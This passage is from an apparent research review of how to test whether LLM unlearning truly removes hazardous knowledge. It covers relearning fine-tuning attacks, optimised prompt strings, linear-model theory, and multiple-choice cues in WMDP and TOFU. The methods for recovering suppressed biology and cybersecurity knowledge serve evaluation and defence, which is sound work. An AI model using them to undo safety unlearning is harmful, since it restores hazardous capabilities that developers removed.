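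Their method, CIR, identifies directions in the model's activations and gradients that are common to many texts and removes them from each unlearning update, so that the update mostly affects what is specific to the target fact. They combined it with MLP breaking, a loss that makes the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers (MLPs) unlike the original outputs.

Sondej and Yang blame the poor results of earlier methods on how much damage evaluators had tolerated. In 50 unlearning runs, the attack usually reversed any progress made after the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%, but progress made before that point survived. They say this explains the near-zero robustness in Deeb and Roger's experiments, which allowed a 5% disruption.

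The two percentages measure different things, however. Deeb and Roger limited the fall in accuracy on retain questions, whereas Sondej and Yang limited the rise in prediction loss, which can change before any answer does. A tighter limit wouldn't have helped the older methods either. When Sondej and Yang limited the rise in loss to 0.1% for gradient difference and circuit breaking, neither method lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by more than one point. They had to allow a 3% rise before these methods unlearned enough to be worth attacking. The stricter limit therefore separates CIR from the older methods, but it doesn't change Deeb and Roger's conclusion about those methods.

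Sondej and Yang report that CIR reduced accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the best older method on biology, and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. These ratios are large partly because the older methods hardly reduced accuracy at all. The scores themselves are more informative, and a later paper reports them for CIR and other methods.

### Scores close to guessing

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* uses the same 80/20 test on Years and the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP-Deduped, again with Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's method, minor component unlearning (MCU), leaves the most common directions out of the unlearning loss. The table gives accuracy on the tested facts after unlearning and then after retraining on the other facts.

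| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

The RMU row largely repeats Deeb and Roger's finding. On cybersecurity and Years, the attack brought the model to about 94% of the original model's score. Recovery was less complete on biology, but in that case RMU had also cut the model's general MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%, so this damage may have limited the recovery.

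The combination in the last row scored only 26.4% on biology after the attack, close to guessing, while its MMLU score stayed at 64.5%. This result is far better than any Deeb and Roger found for pretraining knowledge. MCU also reduced the rise after the attack in Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, two models from other developers.

The test sets were small, though. Sondej and Yang kept only short-answer questions that the model could answer better than by chance, which left 144 on biology and 203 on cybersecurity before splitting. Their breakdown of the cybersecurity results covers 28 test questions, so one question can change the score by more than three points. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* filtered WMDP-Deduped in the same way, and a five-point difference between two of its methods may reflect only a couple of questions.

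Some of the remaining recovery may not be knowledge. In Sondej and Yang's breakdown, the attack raised accuracy on 21 cybersecurity questions. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of these, compared with 14% of the other seven questions. A model that learns from $T$ to prefer long answers would improve on such questions without recovering any knowledge. The WMDP score may therefore stay somewhat above 25% even after complete removal.

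A score near 26% could also come from facts that are hidden more deeply. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* attributes MCU's success to changes in directions that fine-tuning reverses only slowly. That would explain why the attack fails even if the facts were still in the weights. Because the formula takes the maximum over all attacks, a claim of removal would need support from tests with attacks designed to undo MCU.

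### Attacks that include the tested answers

Some recent work tests the model on the same facts used in the attack. *BLADE* (2026) uses a relearning attack that makes one pass through the whole TOFU forget set, so the model sees every answer it is later tested on. The result therefore has to be compared with that of a retrained model.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) comes closer to a held-out-fact test. Its attack uses a random 40 of the 400 question-answer pairs in a TOFU forget set, and its evaluation measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answers for all 400, including those 40. The paper rescales the increase in probability so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means a full return to the pre-unlearning model's level, then averages it over measurements taken between 0 and 64 attack steps. For SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimization,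 the average over three training runs was about 0.33. Adding the paper's own method lowered it to about 0.23.

The 40 answers in the attack make up only a tenth of the test, so memorising them can't easily explain all of the 0.33 figure, but it could explain part of it and perhaps part of the difference between the two methods. Scoring only the other 360 questions would remove this uncertainty without any further training.

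## Why retraining on some facts brings back others

The held-out-fact test depends on fine-tuning a model on one date helping it give another that nobody could infer from the first. Deeb and Roger attribute this effect to the model's general tendency to withhold such facts, which fine-tuning removes. Research on small neural networks, begun in the 1980s, offers a more precise explanation that also covers when the test will miss facts a model still stores.

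### Blurred memories

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a small network to match each of 100 random ten-bit strings with another random string. They then taught it five new pairs without rehearsing the old ones, which damaged its memory of the old pairs. When they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, its performance on the other 50 at first improved almost as much. The result was similar when they retrained it on only ten old pairs and tested the other 90. Hinton and Sejnowski had described the effect a year earlier without analysing it.

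The pairs were random, so none of them held any information about another, but they shared connections because the network stored each pair across many weights. Learning the five new pairs had displaced those weights. Retraining on some of the old pairs pushed all the weights back towards their former values, which also helped the pairs left out. Hinton and Plaut compare this to a camera that has lost its focus. Someone who has a sharp photograph and a blurred one of the same scene can work out a correction that also sharpens the camera's blurred pictures of other scenes.

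They also calculated the size of the effect for a network without a hidden layer. With random inputs of zeros and ones, a small step of training on one pair improves another pair by an average of a quarter as much as training on that other pair directly. If the experimenter retrains 50 pairs, each of them gets the full benefit of its own training and a quarter of the benefit from each of the other 49. A pair left out gets a quarter of the benefit from all 50. The ratio of the two improvements is

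$$\frac{50 \times 0.25}{1 + 49 \times 0.25} \approx 0.94.$$

With ten retrained pairs, the same formula gives 0.77. These ratios apply only to the very start of retraining, and the effect weakens as retraining continues.

### The linear case

Stone and Jupp (2007) proved in *Free-Lunch Learning* that when a linear network relearns some of what it has forgotten, the resulting improvement on the rest can last. This effect, which they call "free-lunch learning", also occurs in people. In an earlier experiment, participants learned the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard, forgot some of them, relearned a portion and then did better on the rest.

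Suppose a model has $n$ weights, written as a vector $w$, and answers a question with input vector $x$ by computing $w \cdot x$. As before, the attacker retrains on the facts in $T$ and the evaluator tests those in $V$. The rows of the matrices $X_T$ and $X_V$ are the input vectors of the two sets, and $w^*$ is a weight vector that answers every question correctly. Unlearning changes the weights from $w^*$ to $w^* + u$, so the total squared error on $V$ is $\lVert X_V u \rVert^2$.

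Each step of gradient descent on $T$ adds some multiple of $T$'s input vectors to the weights. Training can therefore move the weights only within the span of those vectors, meaning the directions that combinations of them can reach. If it continues until the model answers all of $T$ correctly, it removes exactly the part of $u$ that lies in this span. Writing $P_T$ for the projection onto the span, the weights end at

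$$w^* + (I - P_T)\,u.$$

Suppose that $u$ is random and has no preferred direction, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each weight. The average error on $V$ then falls from $\sigma^2 \lVert X_V \rVert^2$ to $\sigma^2 \lVert X_V (I - P_T) \rVert^2$, where the squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. The difference is

$$\sigma^2 \lVert X_V P_T \rVert^2,$$

which is positive unless every input in $V$ is at right angles to every input in $T$. The answers do not appear in this expression, so training on $T$ can improve $V$ even if the two sets of answers have nothing to do with each other.

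A never-trained model that starts with all its weights at zero gets no such benefit. Training on $T$ takes it to $P_T w^*$, which depends only on $T$. If the answers $d_V$ are independent of $T$ and average zero, its expected error on $V$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert d_V \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert X_V P_T w^* \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the error before training, so training either leaves the error the same or raises it. The model previously gave zero on $V$, and its new answers are no better than noise.

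An example with two weights shows both results. Let $T$ be one fact with input $(1, 0)$ and answer 3, and let $V$ be one fact with input $(0.6, 0.8)$ and answer 3.4, so $w^* = (3, 2)$. For the never-trained model, the answer to $V$ is equally likely to be 3.4 or −3.4.

| Model | Weights before → after training on $T$ | Squared error on $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned, $u = (1, 1)$ | (4, 3) → (3, 3) | 1.96 → 0.64 |
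| Unlearned, $u = (1, -1)$ | (4, 1) → (3, 1) | 0.04 → 0.64 |
| Never-trained, answer 3.4 | (0, 0) → (3, 0) | 11.56 → 2.56 |
| Never-trained, answer −3.4 | (0, 0) → (3, 0) | 11.56 → 27.04 |

The unlearned model's average error falls from 1.00 to 0.64, while the never-trained model's rises from 11.56 to 14.80. Either model can do well on a single fact by chance, which is one reason to test many. On average, recovery requires both overlapping inputs and stored answers, so an evaluator can treat improvement on $V$ as evidence that the model had stored the answers.

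Stone and Jupp also show that if the inputs are random, relearning $m$ facts removes on average a share $m/n$ of the error on the others, where $n$ is the number of weights. Relearning 90 facts removes 90% of that error with 100 weights, but only 9% with 1,000 weights. They also considered training on $m$ new facts instead, which removes part of the displacement too but adds another, because $w^*$ never fitted the new facts. The expected improvement is therefore smaller, which may partly explain why fine-tuning attacks tend to recover more when their text is close to what the model once learned.

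Deeb and Roger retrained a model of eight billion weights on 628 facts, which restored most of the lost accuracy on pretraining knowledge. If the share $m/n$ applied literally, this retraining would have removed less than a ten-millionth of the error, and the held-out-fact test would be useless on a language model. The recovery was probably much larger because unlearning trains the model on the forget set, which moves the weights in directions that the forgotten facts have in common rather than at random. Training on $T$ can reverse movement in those directions. In the linear model, if $u$ lies entirely within the span of $T$'s inputs, relearning $T$ removes all of it and every fact in $V$ returns.

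This model illustrates the mechanism but does not prove anything about language models, which are far from linear. Stone and Jupp warn that their results may not carry over to some nonlinear networks.

### Stored facts that do not return

Relearning $T$ does not change the other part of the displacement, $(I - P_T)u$. If all of the error on $V$ comes from that part, the score on $V$ will stay the same, even if a small correction to the weights would restore every answer. This could happen in the case Deeb and Roger warn about, where a separate change to the weights hides each fact.

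Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, proved that relearning can even make the remaining facts worse. In their model, forgetting shrinks all the weights by the same factor $r$. At $r = 0.5$, every answer is exactly half what it should be, and doubling the weights would restore them all, so the model has lost nothing. Yet relearning $T$ raises the expected error on $V$ by

$$(1 - r)^2\, \mathbb{E}\lVert X_V P_T w^* \rVert^2.$$

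For a network with 100 weights that has learned two sets of 50 associations, this roughly doubles the error. At $r = 0$, the formula gives the same rise as for the never-trained model. A held-out-fact test would therefore show no recovery whether the network still stores everything or stores nothing.

The result differs from free-lunch learning because the displacement is no longer random. It points from $w^*$ straight towards zero, so it depends on the answers it hides. Few unlearning methods only shrink the weights, but UNDO, described earlier, shrinks them as one of its steps. Lee and colleagues tested UNDO with relearning curves, which do not have this weakness because the attack trains on text about the tested subject itself.

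Facts can also stay hidden because the attack stops too soon. In the linear model, the rate at which gradient descent reduces the displacement along a direction depends on the square of the size of the inputs in $T$ along that direction. If the inputs are a tenth as large, it needs about a hundred times as many steps. A method that displaces the weights mainly along such directions would look robust to an attack of ordinary length, but a longer attack would undo the displacement. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* gives a similar explanation for the success of MCU.

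### Knowledge hidden on purpose

Deeb and Roger checked their test on a model known to store the facts, which they built using their random birthdays. They froze the second half of the layers and trained the first half until the model gave 98% of the birthdays correctly. Then they froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second half to unlearn the birthdays. This did not change the weights trained on the birthdays, so those weights must still have contained the information.

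They also tried to make the hiding as specific as possible, because if the model could simply withhold all birthdays, training on some of them would naturally bring back the rest. The retain set therefore consisted of other people's random birthdays, which the model still had to give. After unlearning, the model scored 35% on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on the retained ones. Retraining on $T$ quickly raised the score on the forgotten birthdays to 83%, far above the 31.2% that a model without the knowledge could reach.

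The attack can therefore undo hiding that distinguishes one person from another. It is less clear that the attack would work if the model hid each birthday in a different place, because this experiment confined all the hiding to the same half of the network. Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how well the result transfers to knowledge that a model hides in more natural circumstances.

Some evidence suggests that existing methods hide knowledge in a shared place. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal features of unlearned networks and found that many methods succeed mainly because the last layer's features no longer line up with the classifier that turns them into an answer, while the hidden features still separate the classes well. A single misalignment of this sort should be easy to reverse with a few examples.

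Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks small enough for a researcher to see the stored knowledge in the weights. They trained each two-layer network on a logical formula made of several clauses, such as "$x_6$ and $x_{15}$ and $x_{11}$ and $x_{10}$", to output whether at least one clause was true. They treat each clause as a piece of knowledge. Some neurons develop large positive weights for the variables of a clause, which makes the clause visible in the first layer.

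They erased one or two clauses in three ways. The first was gradient ascent. For the second, called a task vector, they trained a copy of the network further on the target clause and subtracted the resulting change from the original weights. For the third, distillation, they trained a new network from random weights to imitate the original on data without the target clause. They then fine-tuned each network on the other clauses only, for up to 60 rounds, and counted the runs in which the network failed to recognise at least 80% of the cases where an erased clause was true.

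| Erasure method | Cosine distance from original weights | Failed to recover, separate variables | Failed to recover, shared variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.002 or less | 54% | 17% |
| Task vector | 0.017 or less | 17% | 0% |
| Distillation | about 1 | 100% | 94% |

A cosine distance of 0 means that the weights point in the same direction as before, and a distance of 1 means that they are at right angles to their original direction. Gradient ascent had left the stored clause almost unchanged, yet in more than half of the runs with separate variables, fine-tuning on other clauses did not bring it back, which makes these runs false negatives. False negatives were much rarer when the clauses shared variables, as the linear case would suggest, since shared variables make the inputs overlap.

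The distilled network serves as an approximate never-trained model. It almost never recovered the erased clause from the others, so false positives were rare. The few recoveries with shared variables occurred only at round 59 and may have resulted from the overlap between clauses or from traces in the original network's outputs.

Fine-tuning on other clauses often failed to reveal that a network still stored the erased clause, but faster relearning did reveal it. When Kodama and colleagues fine-tuned on the erased clause itself, with separate variables, the networks treated with gradient ascent reached 80% after a median of 7 rounds, while the distilled networks needed 17.

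However, the experiment isn't quite a held-out-fact test, because the network had never unlearned the clauses used for fine-tuning, whereas in Deeb and Roger's design the developer unlearns both $T$ and $V$. The 54% figure is therefore better evidence about attacks with retained data than about held-out-fact tests, whose failure rate in these networks might be lower.

Kodama and colleagues also asked whether recovery reverses the erasure or results from random changes to the weights during fine-tuning. For each neuron and clause, they measured how much of the weight change during fine-tuning lay along the same line as the change during erasure. After task-vector erasure, the average share was between 0.91 and 1.00. Two random directions would give only about 0.3 to 0.4 for clauses of four to eight variables, so random change is a poor explanation for the recovery.

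These figures are weaker evidence for reversal than they appear, though. The variables in a clause play interchangeable roles, so almost any training tends to move their weights up or down together, which alone would produce a high share. The measure also doesn't show whether the weights moved back towards their old values or further away. The return of the clause itself is better evidence that they moved back.

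### How much a negative result is worth

A held-out-fact test that finds no recovery should lower an evaluator's confidence that the facts are still stored, by an amount that depends on how often the test misses them. Let $p$ be the evaluator's probability, before the test, that the facts are still stored, and let $m$ now be the chance that the test misses stored facts. If removed facts never appear to return, the probability after a negative result is

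$$\frac{m\,p}{m\,p + (1 - p)}.$$

Suppose the test misses 54% or 17% of stored knowledge, the two miss rates for gradient ascent in the small networks. If the chance that the knowledge is still stored starts at 50%, a negative result lowers it to about 35% or 15%, respectively. But most methods that Deeb and Roger tested on pretraining knowledge had only hidden it, so 90% may be a fairer starting point for a similar method. A negative result then lowers the probability to 83% or 60%. Nobody has measured the miss rate for language models, and it surely differs between unlearning methods.

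An evaluator can estimate it by deliberately hiding facts in the same model, using a method as close as possible to the one under test, and then running the same attack. Deeb and Roger's experiment with frozen layers partly does this for gradient difference on birthdays. Without frozen layers, though, the method could have hidden the birthdays in some other way.

Repeating the test with more random splits into $T$ and $V$ reduces sampling error but does little about these misses. If the model hides each fact separately, every split will give the same negative result. It helps more to add a different kind of attack, such as fine-tuning on the tested subject and comparing the relearning curve with that of a model never trained on the subject.

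A negative result is also weaker evidence of removal when the developer used the same test to choose the unlearning method. Picking the version with the lowest score on $V$ after retraining favours methods that remove facts, but it equally favours methods that hide each fact so that training on the others doesn't recover it.

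## When a model that never learned the facts also improves

A held-out-fact test can also fail in the opposite direction, when the score rises even though the model had no latent knowledge to recover. This happens if training on the attack's questions helps the model answer the held-out ones in some way that doesn't rely on stored knowledge. An evaluator who overlooks this will mistake the rise for evidence of latent knowledge and may reject an unlearning method that worked.

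### Guessing about people who don't exist

Feng and colleagues used TOFU's 200 fictitious authors to demonstrate the problem. They generated ten multiple-choice questions about each author and chose the small model Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU, so its pretraining data can't have included these authors. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose significantly, even though it should have learned nothing useful for the test.

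Feng and colleagues chart their results without giving exact scores. The chart's accuracy axis is marked from 47.5% to 60%, which suggests a rise of around ten points. It also means that Phi-1.5 answered roughly half the questions correctly before any fine-tuning, when random guessing would score 25%. Using 25% as the expected score of a model without the facts would therefore have been too low by more than 20 points, even before fine-tuning.

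Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations in TOFU but don't identify them. One is between authors' names and birthplaces. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) reprint a question about an author born in Kuwait City named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and another about an author born in Taipei named Hsiao Yun-Hwa. Given four names to choose from, a model can match the right one to the city using general knowledge alone, and fine-tuning can teach it that such matches are reliable in this dataset. The invented biographies also have themes, such as a radiologist's child who writes books with medical titles. The right options may also differ from the wrong ones in length or detail, and some of the gain could come from practice at answering with a letter.

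The way the questions were split may have added to the effect. Feng and colleagues treat each question as if it were about a different person, but there are ten questions about each author, and they don't say whether they kept all of an author's questions on the same side of the split. If they drew 500 questions at random, the training set would cover about 94% of the authors. The model could then have learned one fact about an author and inferred another from it.

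The form of the answer mattered a great deal in the main experiment by Yoon and colleagues. They made Llama-2-7B unlearn ten TOFU authors, then tested whether it could give the authors' full names when told, for example, where and when they were born. One set of fine-tuning questions covered other facts about the same authors, and another asked for the full names of different authors in nearly the same words as the test. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the questions about the same authors restored no names, even though those questions contained the names. Fine-tuning on the similarly worded questions about different authors restored names within a few updates.

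This is good evidence of latent knowledge because an answer counted only if the model wrote the whole name. A model that never learned the name "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" can't get it from fine-tuning on authors from Taipei. If the test had offered four names to choose from, the same fine-tuning might have taught that model to pick the one that sounds Kuwaiti.

### Attacking the control first

Deeb and Roger's test requires that no such routes exist, so training on $T$ must not raise accuracy on $V$ in a model that learned neither set. The random birthdays meet this condition, since a model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the attack.

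A score of 31.2% on one set of 157 questions is 49 right answers. Guessing gives 39 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. Since the attack tries several learning rates and keeps the best result, 49 is not far from what luck alone would produce. A random generator chose both the names and the years for the birthdays, which is why they pass the test that TOFU's questions fail.

Deeb and Roger report no such check for their datasets of real facts, where any capable model will have learned some of the answers in pretraining. For WMDP-Deduped, they relied on a filter for similar questions and inspected the pairs that barely passed it. That procedure catches two questions about the same program file, but it misses a pattern that runs through the whole test, such as the right option being the longest, because two questions can share that pattern and have nothing else in common. For the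 biology questions, a tester could run the attack on the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data and released.

Before interpreting a rise in an unlearned model's score, testers should run the whole attack on a model that never learned the facts, using the same fine-tuning questions, search over settings, test and scoring method. If this control stays at chance, cues and practice are unlikely to explain a large rise in the unlearned model's score. If the control improves, testers should subtract its score after the attack, rather than the 25% expected by chance, from the unlearned model's score.

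Subtraction prevents a false alarm, but it also makes real recovery look smaller. Suppose that a share $s$ of four-option questions can be answered from cues alone and that the model has recovered a share $k$ of the facts behind the rest. It guesses whenever it has neither a cue nor the fact. Its lead over the control is then

$$U - N = \tfrac{3}{4}\,k\,(1 - s).$$

With no cues and half the facts recovered, the unlearned model leads the control by 37.5 points. If cues reveal 40% of the answers, the control scores 55%, the unlearned model scores 77.5%, and the lead shrinks to 22.5 points. The index $R$ from the section on relearning curves corrects for this, because the base model's lead shrinks in the same proportion. But the sampling error stays about the same, so a small recovery becomes harder to detect. Removing the cues from the test is better.

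### Answering WMDP without reading the question

WMDP's biology questions contain many such cues. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, 21 points above chance, without any knowledge of biology. If a model learns that habit from the questions used in a fine-tuning attack, a rise from 25% to 46% on the full set is weak evidence that it has recovered any knowledge.

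O'Brien and colleagues built two cleaner versions of the WMDP test. For the first, they showed three large models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct answer 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3 probably hadn't memorised the test, because its reported training data end in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three models got right, which left 868. If the models had guessed independently, all three would have been right on only about 20 questions.

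Based on these figures, the three models scored between 27% and 34% on the 868 remaining questions when they saw only the options. These scores are much closer to chance, but they make the cleaned set look freer of cues than it is, because the researchers had removed questions that these models got right. A fourth model might find cues that the three missed.

The next table gives the scores of O'Brien and colleagues' own models on both groups of questions, this time with the question shown:

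| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

All three models do better on the guessable questions, as expected. But these questions also depend on biology, because the filtered models trail the unfiltered model by 17 and 24 points on them, compared with about 9 points on the remaining questions. If they tested only exam technique, the three models should have scored about the same. One published example is about what the enzyme RNA-dependent RNA polymerase does in influenza viruses, and a virologist could pick out the only true statement among the options without seeing the question. The screening therefore removes some questions that test real knowledge, along with the cues. This is acceptable for a test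 of recovery, because the remaining questions are harder to answer correctly without the facts.

The second version, called "cloze", has 1,076 questions. The model receives only the question, and the tester computes the probability it assigns to each of the four answers, corrected for length. This prevents the model from comparing the options or picking the longest. O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "Both A and C" among the answers. The cloze version is much harder: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct falls from 72.4% on the full multiple-choice set to 46.3%, and O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model falls from 52.8% to 36.3%. Their filtered models score at about chance.

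In one attack, O'Brien and colleagues added a disturbance to the models' activations, which they had optimised on 32 other questions to produce correct answers. It raised the filtered models' scores surprisingly well on the multiple-choice version but did little on the cloze version. They suspect that the disturbance produced a general trick for answering multiple-choice questions. Without a control, researchers would probably have mistaken the same rise in an unlearned model for recovered knowledge.

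### Practice at the test and false biology

Filtering could lower a score by removing documents that teach a model how exams work. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training data, which they had screened with their list of suspect terms. On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%. Because the gap between them hardly changed, the filtered model's lower score must come mostly from what it doesn't know about biology.

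In the experiment, practice also produced about two points of false recovery, but that figure probably doesn't carry over to other models. O'Brien and colleagues had already included 8.4 billion tokens of Flan, a collection of instructions and exam-style questions, in the last phase of pretraining, so both models had plenty of practice before the extra fine-tuning. Practice has much more to repair when an unlearning method has damaged a model's ability to reply with a letter. The 868 questions also exclude many of the cues that a model could learn to exploit through practice. Phi-1.5 gained several times as much on the TOFU questions, which were not filtered to remove such cues.

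A less expected case came from an attempt to strengthen filtering. O'Brien and colleagues thought a model that had learned false biology might be harder to teach the truth. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite WMDP's biology forget corpus in two ways. The milder version replaced numbers, technical terms and the names of organisms or genes with wrong ones that a layperson wouldn't notice. The stronger version scrambled the text thoroughly and filled it with school-level material about the parts of a cell. The researchers then mixed these documents into the last phase of the filtered models' pretraining.

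The false documents seemed to slow later fine-tuning attacks a little when the researchers scored the models by multiple choice. Otherwise, the documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. O'Brien and colleagues write that training on incorrect biology "cannot teach an LLM correct facts if done correctly", and they suspect the documents made the models more attuned to biological concepts, which let them exploit cues in the questions.

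Another possible explanation is that part of the rise was fresh learning. For the milder rewriting, they instructed Claude to leave common knowledge as it was and change only material at college level or above. Some true biology therefore stayed in the text, and it may have helped the model answer the easier questions or rule out options. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but neither involves latent knowledge that the false documents could have recovered, except for whatever the filter had missed.

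False documents could still be useful as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. A tester could fine-tune one copy of a never-trained model on the real attack text and another on a version with the relevant facts replaced. If both copies improve equally, the gain comes from the text's subject and style, but if the first improves more, the difference measures what the facts taught it. The results above suggest that such a control is hard to produce, because every relevant fact has to be replaced.

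### Letters, answer texts and written answers

How a tester reads off the model's answer can decide whether there is a recovery to explain. In the fine-tuning attacks by Feng and colleagues, which used 50 samples or fewer, unlearned models tended to regain the base model's accuracy by letter but not by answer text, and the NPO models fell furthest short. With $p$ for the question and its lettered options, $q$ for the question alone and $|a|$ for the length of an answer $a$, the two scoring rules pick

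$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \Pr(\ell \mid p) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1,\dots,a_4\}} \frac{1}{|a|}\log \Pr(a \mid q).$$

The second rule works much as it does in the cloze test. The conclusion about NPO depends on which rule is used, because the same fine-tuned weights look almost fully recovered under one rule and much less recovered under the other.

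In a related experiment, Feng and colleagues put an optimised string of 100 tokens in front of each question instead of fine-tuning the model. The string may itself carry information about the answers. The RMU model's letter score rose from 29.9% to 53.9%, compared with 64.4% for the base model, so the attack recovered about 70% of the score lost to unlearning. When the model had to write its answer, the score rose from 10.6% to 26.3%, compared with 59.7% for the base model, so the attack recovered only about a third of the loss.

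The form of the answer can even reverse the ranking of two unlearning methods. For each of the first 100 biology questions, Feng and colleagues searched for a short string that would make a model give the right answer, and counted a success if the string was short enough. They did this for three tasks:

| Task | Base model | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the right letter the most probable of the four | 98% | 93% | 86% |
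| Make the right letter the most probable of all tokens | 90% | 42% | 47% |
| Make the model write the right answer | 31% | 25% | 43% |

In the first row, NPO seems to have removed slightly more than RMU. In the last row, the NPO model gives more correct answers than the base model did before any unlearning. With 100 questions per cell, each figure has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the last row is only suggestive. RMU's drop from 93% to 42% is far too large to be chance, and the only change between those two results is whether the model can choose tokens other than the four letters.

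These experiments are part of a broader criticism of how the field evaluates unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a review of twelve unlearning methods, finds that evaluations on WMDP rely mostly on multiple-choice accuracy, which gives only a narrow view of what a method achieved.

When a model's score rises under scoring by letter but not as much under scoring by answer text, there are at least three possible causes. The attack may have taught the model to handle multiple choice, in which case the rise is a false positive. It may have restored enough knowledge to recognise an answer but too little to produce it. Or it may have fully restored the facts, but scoring by answer text fails to detect them, for instance because unlearning lowered the probability of those particular words. This last possibility is worth considering with NPO, which trains a model to make the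 forget set's own wording less probable.

A never-trained control scored under both rules can show which cause is at work, while comparing the rules without one can't. If the control's letter score also rises, practice or cues are responsible. If it stays flat, the unlearned model must have had something stored. Where no control exists, a crude substitute is the score that models reach without seeing the question. Three large models scored 50% to 55% on the full biology set from the options alone. Łucki and colleagues' RMU model scored above that range, at 61.6%, after fine-tuning on ten biology passages, but their NPO model scored within it, at 52.7%. The NPO model had also practised on multiple-choice questions during the attack, so its recovery is more doubtful.

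### What recovery in one format is worth to an attacker

A rise that appears only in multiple choice can still matter. If a control has ruled out cues and practice, the model holds information about the answers, and an attacker can use a model that only recognises the right one. Someone who has narrowed a problem to a few possibilities, using a textbook or another model, may only need a reliable way to choose among them. Feng and colleagues have doubts about multiple choice, but they hold that a model which can still generate forgotten information in some other format "has not truly unlearned". They recommend that researchers test each model in several formats and report all the results.

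The attacker benefits less than the benchmark score suggests, though. WMDP always includes the right answer among its four options, while an attacker has to find the candidates first and can't be sure that any of them is right. A model that recovers only the ability to choose is little help to someone who doesn't know what the possibilities are, so the score on written answers is more relevant for that person.

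Partial recovery can matter for a similar reason. If a model regains a third of the hazardous facts, the attacker may not know which third, but can check some of the answers against published sources or ask again in different words. How useful partial recovery is depends on how many of the facts a task requires and how serious a wrong answer would be, neither of which a benchmark average measures.

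A false positive gives an attacker nothing. A model that has learned to choose the longest option, or to match a Kuwaiti name to Kuwait City, is using shortcuts that depend on how the test was written and don't work on real problems. A tester therefore has to run the control, a model that never learned the facts, before asking how dangerous a partial recovery is. The evidence needed then depends on the claim. An improvement in one format is enough to show that unlearning left information behind, provided the control doesn't improve in that format too. Claiming that the information was removed requires the unlearned model to do no better than the control in every format the tester can try.

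## Matching models for general capability

A control model that was never trained on the facts shows how much a model can gain from an attack without having stored them. Comparing it with an unlearned model assumes that the two are otherwise equally good learners, which is often false. Unlearning may have damaged the whole model, so it learns every subject slowly. A model whose training data was filtered may lack related knowledge, such as ordinary microbiology, that would make papers on dangerous viruses easier to learn from. The models may also start from different scores, which changes how much each can gain.

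*UNO* (2025) applied the same attack, 50 update steps on 20 examples, to unlearned image generators and to one retrained without the forgotten class. Afterwards, every unlearned generator produced that class less often than the retrained one when the images were handwritten digits, but more often when they were photographs of faces. Stored knowledge of a digit can't explain why a generator relearns it more slowly than one that never saw it. Unlearning may have damaged the generator in general or made that particular digit harder to learn, and the relearning results alone don't show which.

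### Damage that looks like resistance

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* contains a clear case of this problem in language models. The study measures how sensitive a model's predictions on a body of text $C$ are to each weight $\theta_i$:

$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2,$$

where $L$ is the prediction loss on a passage $x$. It then reports how far unlearning moved the whole set of sensitivities, as a percentage of their original size. In Llama-3.1-8B, RMU moved them by 7.05% on hazardous text and by only 0.24% on Wikipedia text. Gradient ascent moved them by 4.17% on hazardous text and 15.26% on Wikipedia, so it changed the model's handling of ordinary text more than its handling of the target.

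The researchers then attacked each unlearned model with the same LoRA fine-tuning, which made five passes through 50 documents from the forget corpus, or roughly 60 steps. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack for six of the methods. The neighbouring questions come from MMLU's virology and college biology tests, and the general ones come from its other subjects. The last column shows the average gain on hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

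| Method | Hazardous biology | Neighbouring biology | General | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no attack | 69.8% | 77.5% | 65.7% | – |
| DPO | 64.1% → 69.8% | 72.5% → 75.0% | 64.1% → 65.7% | 5.9 |
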